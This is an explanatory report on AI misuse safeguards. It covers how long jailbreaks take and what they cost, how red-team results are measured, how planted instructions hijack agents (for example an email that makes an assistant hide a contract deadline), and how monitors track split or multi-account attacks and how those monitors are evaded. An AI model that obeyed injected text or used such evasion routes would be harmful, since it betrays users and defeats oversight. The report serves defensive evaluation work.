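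Jailbreak times can differ as much between companies' models as between generations. In its 2025 comparisons, the Institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak one recent model for biological misuse and about five hours to jailbreak another. On the steady-rate assumption, two equally strong systems would show a gap of at least tenfold in a given direction about 9% of the time by chance, so this pair alone is weak evidence of a real difference. Times also varied by type of request. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Even in a well-defended category, models sometimes answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

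Part of the explanation is how many people ask similar questions for harmless reasons. The Institute notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because a company can block it broadly without annoying its customers. Hacking has many harmless uses, since companies that defend networks look for the same flaws as attackers. This may help explain why the cyber rounds of 2026 still ended within hours.

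General ability explains very little of how well a model resists attack. In a public contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of graduate-level science accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains so far to targeted investment, despite having once heard people predict that smarter models would see through the tricks. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, because an attacker can hold the whole conversation in a language or code that it understands but the weaker model monitoring it does not.

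The Institute broke an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, in about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. People who hold the weights can cheaply train away the refusals and run the model without monitors, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested such a model in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak for the previous model that somebody had shared on social media. It worked every time without modification and took them about 15 minutes. An attack that invented a privileged identity for the user took 45 minutes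 to develop, and one that placed a fake safety assessment at the start of the model's reply took 150 minutes. Each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Open weights do not fully explain this result, because the researchers used DeepSeek's official API, where the company runs the servers and could put classifiers around the model. DeepSeek could also have tested the new model against a jailbreak already circulating for the old one. Struppek and colleagues attribute the successes to "low-skill attackers". That description is fair for anyone who copies the public jailbreak, but specialists developed the other two attacks, and a beginner might need far longer than they did.

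FAR.AI later compared models by how much it cost to jailbreak them, using a toolkit that automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks. Its July 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes sending several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It put the cost of an attack that worked across all domains at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

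This comparison between companies is fairer than one based on expert hours because every model faced the same tools under the same conditions. But $14,000 is the price of one method, and a skilled person may find a cheaper one. Anthropic valued its top bounty at $520 an hour for a skilled attacker, and at that rate $14,000 buys 27 hours of work. The Institute's experts had often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible because the experts could invent new attacks and see inside the safeguards, and because OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported before the launch. FAR.AI found that for some models, an attacker's expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

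### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could score 100% or almost zero, depending on whether the testers disguised their requests. OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better defended model. With its outer safeguards removed, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in an evaluation that drew on synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic. For the Astra system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts specifically to jailbreak GPT models, and Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in that set.

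| Fixed set of attack prompts | GPT-5.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The way testers choose prompts can considerably exaggerate progress. On these numbers, Astra went from hardly any resistance to almost complete resistance in two months, but OpenAI points out that it designed the prompts to defeat the earlier models, so their low scores are expected. Suppose testers collect a thousand attacks and keep the hundred that beat the old model. The old model then scores zero by construction. If 10% of attacks also beat the new model, independently of whether they beat the old one, the new model will resist about 90 of the hundred and look much better without being any stronger.

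As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra cannot have done well on those only by learning that attacker's patterns. OpenAI also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers read each answer and changed their strategy over several turns. A model passes this test over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra improved on its predecessors here too, and this result is better evidence than the table, although this test also left out the production safeguards.

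Fixed prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is, as well as make an old model look bad. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on published defences that had looked strong against fixed prompts, and most of the defences failed. A developer can train on a fixed list of prompts or similar ones, but a live attacker keeps adjusting.

The same problem affects tests of monitors. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. Testers who choose a strategy that the monitor happens to catch will report that the monitor is reliable.

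Fixed lists are still useful because they take few resources to run and allow an exact comparison between two versions of a system, so a developer can check that an update has not reopened an old weakness. OpenAI ran Astra against its collection of historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have failed such a check in 15 minutes.

### How far to trust the hours

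The main advantage of measuring expert time over a score on a list is that experts adapt their attacks, but their skills and methods also change from one round to the next. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's private testers also return launch after launch, and the company values them partly because they already know its policies and safeguards. If a team has become twice as fast since the last model but again needs six hours, the new safeguards are about twice as hard to break, yet the published figure is the same. The team could correct for this by attacking the old model again in the same week, using its current methods and a class of requests it has not tried on either model.

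An outsider would probably need more hours than the published figures, because the testers were skilled and had inside access. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

Bans are harder to allow for because testers who are exempt from them never lose an account. If an expert triggers 200 flags on the way to a working jailbreak and the company closes accounts after 20, an outsider would have needed ten accounts and a way to keep the company from connecting them. If the expert triggers only five flags, bans would not have hindered an outsider. The published results do not give the number of flags, which a company could easily count from its logs.

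Automation further weakens the link between hours and difficulty. The Institute introduced the automated attack that beat Anthropic's original classifiers. Once such a tool exists, an expert's hours reflect the time needed to set it up more than the number of attempts the safeguard withstood.

If a team stops testing after 40 hours without finding a bypass, the result shows only that finding one would take the team more than 40 hours. OpenAI's account of the four firms' work on Astra does not say how long the testing lasted or how many hours the firms spent on it, so a reader cannot tell how much effort went into testing that found nothing.

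Finally, the published time usually applies to a version that the company has since changed. The Institute's six-hour figure is for GPT-5.5 before OpenAI's last fixes. The version that customers used may have taken much longer to break, or only six hours again with a small variation on the same attack, but the configuration problem prevented the Institute from finding out.

### The "security theater" criticism

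Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, object that people use "red-teaming" for exercises that differ widely in purpose, target, testers and use of findings. Without an agreed scope, they argue, presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the Institute's testing rounds. They have a defined target, a universal jailbreak for a stated class of requests, and their findings lead to repairs. They have also repeatedly embarrassed the companies, which a display meant to reassure would be unlikely to do. The criticism applies better when a company announces that experts attacked its model for weeks but doesn't say what they were looking for, or when nobody independent has checked the repairs.

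Safeguards are still hard to compare across laboratories. FAR.AI observes that they have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether either model is secure. It proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand because other companies already defend against them. A model that fails has a known and fixable weakness, but FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because a model that passes may still fall to an attack that is not on the list.

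Companies have a good reason to keep some details private. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the full version contains information that could help attackers, and the Institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. But most of what a reader needs in order to interpret a result would be of little use to an attacker. A good report of a red-team exercise would state:

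- which version of the system the testers attacked, which safeguards were switched on, and what the company changed afterwards;
- what kind of requests they used, who wrote them, and how many had to succeed before an attack counted as universal;
- how the graders judged an answer, and in particular whether they compared it with one from an unguarded model or only checked that the model had not refused;
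- how many people took part, how well they already knew this company's safeguards, and how the hours were spread among them;
- what the testers could see that a customer cannot, and at what point an ordinary account would have lost access;
- how many queries and how much computing time the attack needed in addition to human work;
- why the testing ended, with the hours spent even when nobody found anything;
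- whether the same people attacked the repaired system again, and whether they tried new attacks or only repeated the one that the company had just fixed.

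## AI agents attacked repeatedly through the content they read

An agent that sorts email, browses the web or edits code spends much of its time reading text written by strangers. If that text contains an attacker's instructions and the agent follows them, the attacker has bypassed the safeguards without opening an account. Banning the victim's account would not remove the planted text, so prompt injection needs different controls from jailbreaks by account holders.

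### How an agent comes across a planted instruction

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The assistant uses a tool to fetch the inbox, and the text of the emails enters the model's input. One email looks like marketing but tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

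The attack is possible because the model receives the request and the emails as one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report on tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as an old computer security problem, in which a system that does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data sometimes mistakes data for instructions. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but this training can fail where a strict separation would not. A coding agent may encounter planted text in a comment or configuration file, and a browsing agent may encounter it in an advertisement or sidebar.

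The user may never notice an attack. Many products show a log of what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check in practice. So in most of their scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

### Controls that work when the attacker has no account

An AI company can filter what an agent reads and check what the agent is about to do. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect the result of each tool call and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The default "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines these probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions, so they are less likely to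 fail on the same attack than two filters that read the same text.

The user or the business can limit what the agent may do, for example by letting it read email but not send it. They can also require confirmation before a payment or a deletion. Confirmation works best when the agent asks rarely and says exactly what it is about to do. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands in a morning will probably approve the next one without reading it. Confirmation also protects only against the actions that designers thought to include, and few would have included marking an email as read.

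Alerts and fast updates limit the damage from an attack that has already worked somewhere. A user alerted to suspicious instructions on a web page knows to check what the agent did after reading it. Once the company has a copy of the planted text, it can add that text to the filters on its servers, which protects every user at once. The website owner or email provider can also remove the text. These measures cannot recall messages that an agent has already forwarded.

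### The tests of early 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute and several AI companies from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, attackers had to make a shopping assistant buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and government experts could settle appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every kind of task attackers tried on it.

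Participants could type their attack to the agent directly or plant it in data that the agent would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, and planted attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The overall success rate was 12.7% per session but only about 3.4% per attempt.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part in the contest. One query was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and after ten queries most models had failed in nearly all of them. An attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks can expect results like these, but a beginner can't. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

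The American government's tests, published in January 2025, had already distinguished two reasons why persistent attackers succeed more often. The first is that they can adapt their attacks to the model. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. British and American testers then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

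The second reason is that an attack that fails once may work when repeated unchanged. CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% for one try to 80% over 25 tries. It would have been close to 100% if every attack had had a 57% chance on each try, but some attacks hardly ever worked, however often the testers repeated them.

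### Why the number of attempts changes the answer

Two systems with the same success rate per attempt can give a patient attacker very different chances. In each row of this table, 1% of single attempts succeed.

| What produces the 1% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One scenario in ten is weak, with a 10% chance per attempt | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
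| One scenario in a hundred always fails, and the others never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, an attacker can succeed just by trying enough times, and the developer has no particular weakness to fix. In the last row, repeating an attack doesn't help, but anyone who finds the weak scenario can exploit it every time. The developer can also find it by testing each scenario once, and then fix it.

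A single percentage doesn't show how often repeated attacks would succeed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model, which withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of those planted in outside content. If the remaining 2.87% always occurred in the same scenarios, making a hundred attempts in each scenario would produce at least one success in only 2.87% of them, but if each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, that figure would be about 95%.

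Real systems tend to fall between the extremes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 in which the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. An automated attack program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes occurred in one scenario, whereas the same number spread at random would have affected about nine.

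An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was vulnerable in many more scenarios. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on it succeeded 17.8% of the time in computer use without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts, so about a fifth of the scenarios must have been much harder than the rest. With safeguards, the success rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero even without safeguards.

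Reports should therefore give the attack success rate within one, ten and a hundred attempts. One attempt corresponds to a stranger who plants a single message and never learns the result. Ten corresponds to someone who tries several wordings, perhaps after a little practice on their own account. A hundred corresponds to someone who uses an automated program or can reach many victims. If the rate hardly rises between ten and a hundred attempts, the developer should look for a few weak scenarios, but if it keeps rising, the protection depends on attackers giving up.

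The number of targets can matter as much as the number of attempts on each one. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, an individual user is fairly safe, but the attacker can expect one success on average.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan held a second contest in late 2025, in which attackers could use only planted instructions. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used specialised tools, such as those for shops or clinics (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

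For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Even so, after about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, attackers had broken only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Much of the growth in successful attacks on this model must have come from attackers returning to scenarios that they or others had already broken.

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template, with only small wording changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how different models follow instructions.

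The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adjust to the agent's replies over several turns.

System cards now use a benchmark of attacks from these contests. On the version in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against that model in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. The chances were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5 and 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among the other companies' models compared, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% in fifteen attempts. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding in fifteen attempts,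 compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

These numbers probably make the strongest models look more robust than they are. Gray Swan chose attacks that transferred well between the models in its contests, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets there, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model withstands attacks developed on other systems. Since attacks on weaker models rarely transfer to stronger ones, someone working directly on Fable 5.1 might achieve a success rate considerably higher than 1%.

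For coding and computer use, Anthropic also runs Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. Anthropic's browser test uses attacks by professional testers instead. The table shows results for models with extended thinking on.

| Surface and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
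|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5, Shade | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5, attacks by professional testers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The two coding rows show that a good filter may help little against a persistent attacker. In both, the probes cut the share of successful attempts to less than a quarter. They also completely protected 13 scenarios against the older program, but only two against the stronger one, because an attack that still works one time in eight will almost certainly work within 200 attempts.

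The strength of the attacker matters just as much. Claude Sonnet 5 looked very robust against the older attack program, which broke 7 of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts. Gray Swan then trained the program for longer and on more varied attacks. Given the same scenarios and the same number of attempts, it broke 36 of the 40 and succeeded 19.47% of the time. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the program had practised on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers know their target less well and risk detection with every attempt. That is a good reason not to treat 19.47% as a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed, but the earlier 0.3% is no better a forecast.

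Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in coding come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. In the test with the stronger attack program, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, which must have followed the attacker's instructions in roughly nine out of ten of those cases. The classifier is meant to stop people from getting help with hacking, but here it sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 itself is immune, because Gray Swan trained the attack program on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged.

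The browser result is the most encouraging. With auto mode on, no attack worked on Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, and an attack worked on Opus 4.8 in only one. The Decoder contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. As with bounties in which nobody finds a jailbreak, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The attacker also had only ten attempts per scenario, not 200. In the September version of the browser test, the attacks came from work on an older model, Opus 4.7. If that was also true in July, nobody had yet tried to design an attack specifically against auto mode.

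*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The firm reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Testing that continues after launch

Live bounties correct part of the bias in replayed attacks, because participants attack the current model and can respond to what it does. Anthropic had included bounty results in earlier system cards, but it released Opus 5 in July 2026 while that model's bounty was still in preparation. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, described a three-week public bounty that Reflection was sponsoring with other leading laboratories, and called it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. The bounty targets production agents, including the software that gives the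 model its tools, so it can reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss.

Gray Swan has also turned its contest into a series, with rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Fixed collections of attacks become outdated quickly. Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark from the spring 2025 contest because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Updating the collection can make the same model look worse. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Part of the rise may have come from testing the model with its fallback in September, but Fable 5.1's results on this benchmark were about the same with and without the fallback, so the new attacks probably account for most of it.

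People can't repeat such a contest after every update, but an automated program can attack each new version of a product overnight. Automated testing is most useful when something other than the model changes, such as a new tool or a classifier that hands work to an older model. It also gives the company new attacks to train its probes on before a criminal plants something similar. The jump in Sonnet 5's figures came from a stronger program attacking a model that was already on sale, and without further testing the company would have kept relying on the 0.3% figure.

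Continuous testing, like testing before release, finds only the kinds of attack the testing program has learned to search for. The company has to rely on users' reports and the text its agents encounter in live use to learn how many people are planting instructions, and where.

### Protection by taking abilities away

Some security researchers conclude that dependable protection has to come from limits on what an agent can do, which hold even if the agent is deceived. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from deciding which steps it takes. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance similarly advises developers to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to build the system so that it can do little harm.

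Removing an agent's ability to take a harmful action protects against repeated attacks more reliably than a filter does. If a filter cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 9% to 2%, a persistent attacker can still get through, but needs four or five times as many attempts on average. An agent with no means of sending money can't make a fraudulent payment, however many times it is attacked. This protection also doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, so a company doesn't have to retest it each time someone trains a better attack program.

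According to Anthropic, the danger comes from an agent being able to both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Removing either ability removes much of the risk but may also defeat the purpose of having the agent. For example, an assistant that cannot send email can still draft replies, but the user has to check and send each one. Another design has the agent plan its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. Instructions in that content then cannot add steps, whether they are planted or legitimate, so the agent could not carry out a request such as "do what my manager asks in her last email".

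Restrictions interfere with some tasks much more than others, so a single rule for all agents makes little sense. Of the five malicious tasks that CAISI repeated, running a program from an unknown address combined a high success rate with some of the worst consequences. Users of an office assistant would hardly notice if it lost that ability. A coding agent routinely installs software from the internet, so its restriction has to be narrower, perhaps a list of approved sources or a sealed environment without access to passwords. Asking the user to confirm an action is a compromise between these two approaches, and is worth the interruption mainly for irreversible actions.

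Strict permissions do not stop every attack. An email assistant with read-only access cannot mark a message about a contract deadline as read, but an attacker can still get it to leave the message out of its summary. A user who relies on the summary will then miss the deadline.

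## Detecting attacks spread over many requests and accounts

Someone who attacks an AI system through their own accounts leaves the AI company a record of every request, unlike an attacker who plants text on a web page. The company can use that record for batch-level monitoring, which means looking for patterns across many requests or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. This can expose an attack even when no single request looks harmful, such as when an attacker splits a harmful task into a few innocent questions. It can also expose an attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of variations on a forbidden request until one gets through.

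### Splitting a harmful task into harmless questions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. The attacker runs a weak model without safeguards and has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model cannot do the task alone, but it can break the task into smaller questions. The strong model answers many of these because each looks harmless, and the weak model uses the replies to work out a final answer.

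The test needed questions that were too hard for the weak model and that the strong one would refuse. The researchers had a model rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five tries. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

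GPT-5 almost always refused when asked directly, so it gave the right answer only 1.3% of the time. With up to twelve calls per question, the best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the question raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than splitting. Splitting is therefore most useful against models that refuse firmly, because it relies on questions they have little reason to refuse.

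Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so 50.6% is only about twice chance, and choosing an option is much easier than carrying out a biological project. The benefit also depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers define uplift as the attacker's success rate minus the weak model's success rate on its own. When they used Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, in place of the weak model, it scored 73% alone and gained nothing from GPT-5's help.

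### What a detector gains by remembering

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a detector that reads one prompt at a time. The harmful prompts were pieces of the refused questions, and the harmless ones were pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

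The researchers then judged users instead of individual prompts. Checking a user's last few dozen requests works until the attacker sends enough harmless ones that the revealing ones are no longer among them. So for each user they kept the 30 most suspicious prompts out of as many as 400 and had a model read them together. With Llama-3-70B reading them, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so saving suspicious prompts helps more when the model reading them is good at relating them to one another.

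Most flags were still wrong. The table shows the share of flags that were correct when each detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Flags that were right, one prompt at a time | Flags that were right, 30 prompts per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
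| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Without memory, the detector did little better than flagging prompts at random. With memory, attackers gained little by adding more harmless requests, but more than four in five flags still fell on honest users. The paper's table lists this figure as a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest users who were flagged. Attackers are much rarer in a real service than in this simulation, so the share of wrong flags would be even higher there.

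A monitor can also follow a single conversation from the start. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that most such monitors caught 78% to 96% of split tasks when allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations. The first flag came at a useful moment, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal, in only 14% to 50% of the attacks. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A company that blocks on such a flag interrupts someone who has not yet done anything wrong, but it can still use the flag as a reason to watch more closely.

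The benchmark also includes conversations in which the model refuses at the first harmful step. The better monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose, since there is nothing left to block, but a refused request may still be evidence about the account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for many near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied, which strongly suggest that someone is searching for a jailbreak. A single refusal is much weaker evidence, because many people ask one bad question and move on.

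### When almost everyone is honest

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct flag. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct flags to about 9%.

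Sending flagged conversations to a slower, better check, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do, helps more. If the second check keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, 94 real cases and about 100 false ones remain, so nearly half the flags are real. Human reviewers can read 194 conversations carefully, but would struggle with 10,000. However, if the second check keeps 20% of the false alarms because the same harmless questions confuse both checks, about 2,000 remain and only 4.5% of the flags are real.

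The first check mainly needs to use little compute and miss few attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe that checks a session token by token. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a hacking test, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. It reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. If the probe's rates held for whole conversations and one in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 5,400 would identify a harmful conversation. A company couldn't ban people on that basis, but it would need to run the second check, which takes more compute, on only about 5% of the traffic.

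Account history also helps. Suppose the ten million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 conversations each, and the 100 harmful ones belong to ten attackers with ten each. The company can wait until an account has collected several flags before acting on it.

| Flags needed before review | Attackers found | Honest accounts reviewed | Share of reviewed accounts that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
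| 1 | 10 | about 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | about 460 | 2% |
| 3 | 10 | about 15 | 40% |
| 4 | 10 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

These figures are better than a company could expect in practice, because they are based on the assumption that every honest user is equally likely to set off a false alarm. But a toxicologist or a security tester will set off the same detector repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 of the honest accounts belong to such specialists, and the detector flags 2% of their conversations instead of 0.1%. About 140 of the specialists would reach four flags, and the attackers' share of reviewed accounts would fall from 96% to less than 7%. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on the specialists for whom the system is most useful.

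An attacker can defeat the four-flag rule by having each of the ten harmful conversations on a different account. No account then collects more than one flag for harmful use. The company has to connect the accounts to notice the attack.

### Connecting requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind and a monitor for it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. In the attack, a weaker model directs several copies of a stronger one through hacking exercises, and each copy sees only a task that looks like ordinary engineering. The weaker model solved none of the hardest exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when directing the stronger copies. A standard monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

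Their own monitor begins with the same standard check, which gives each request a suspicion score. It then groups the request with similar requests from all users. If the request scores high, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Because the system rarely calls that model, about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

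With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks but refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The benefit shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a commercial service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A 1.47% refusal rate is roughly thirty times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers refuse. At present, such a monitor seems better suited to choosing cases for review than to blocking them.

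Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The weaknesses they found led to a redesign. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to do. People who develop a jailbreak reuse earlier versions of it, so their attempts resemble one another even after they switch accounts.

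Similarity between requests is weaker evidence once attackers know that the company is looking for it. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping similar requests cut a leading automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but that attacks adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100% of the time. The defender in that study could see only the requests, not the accounts behind them, so the result is a reason to combine similarity with account data rather than to stop tracking past requests.

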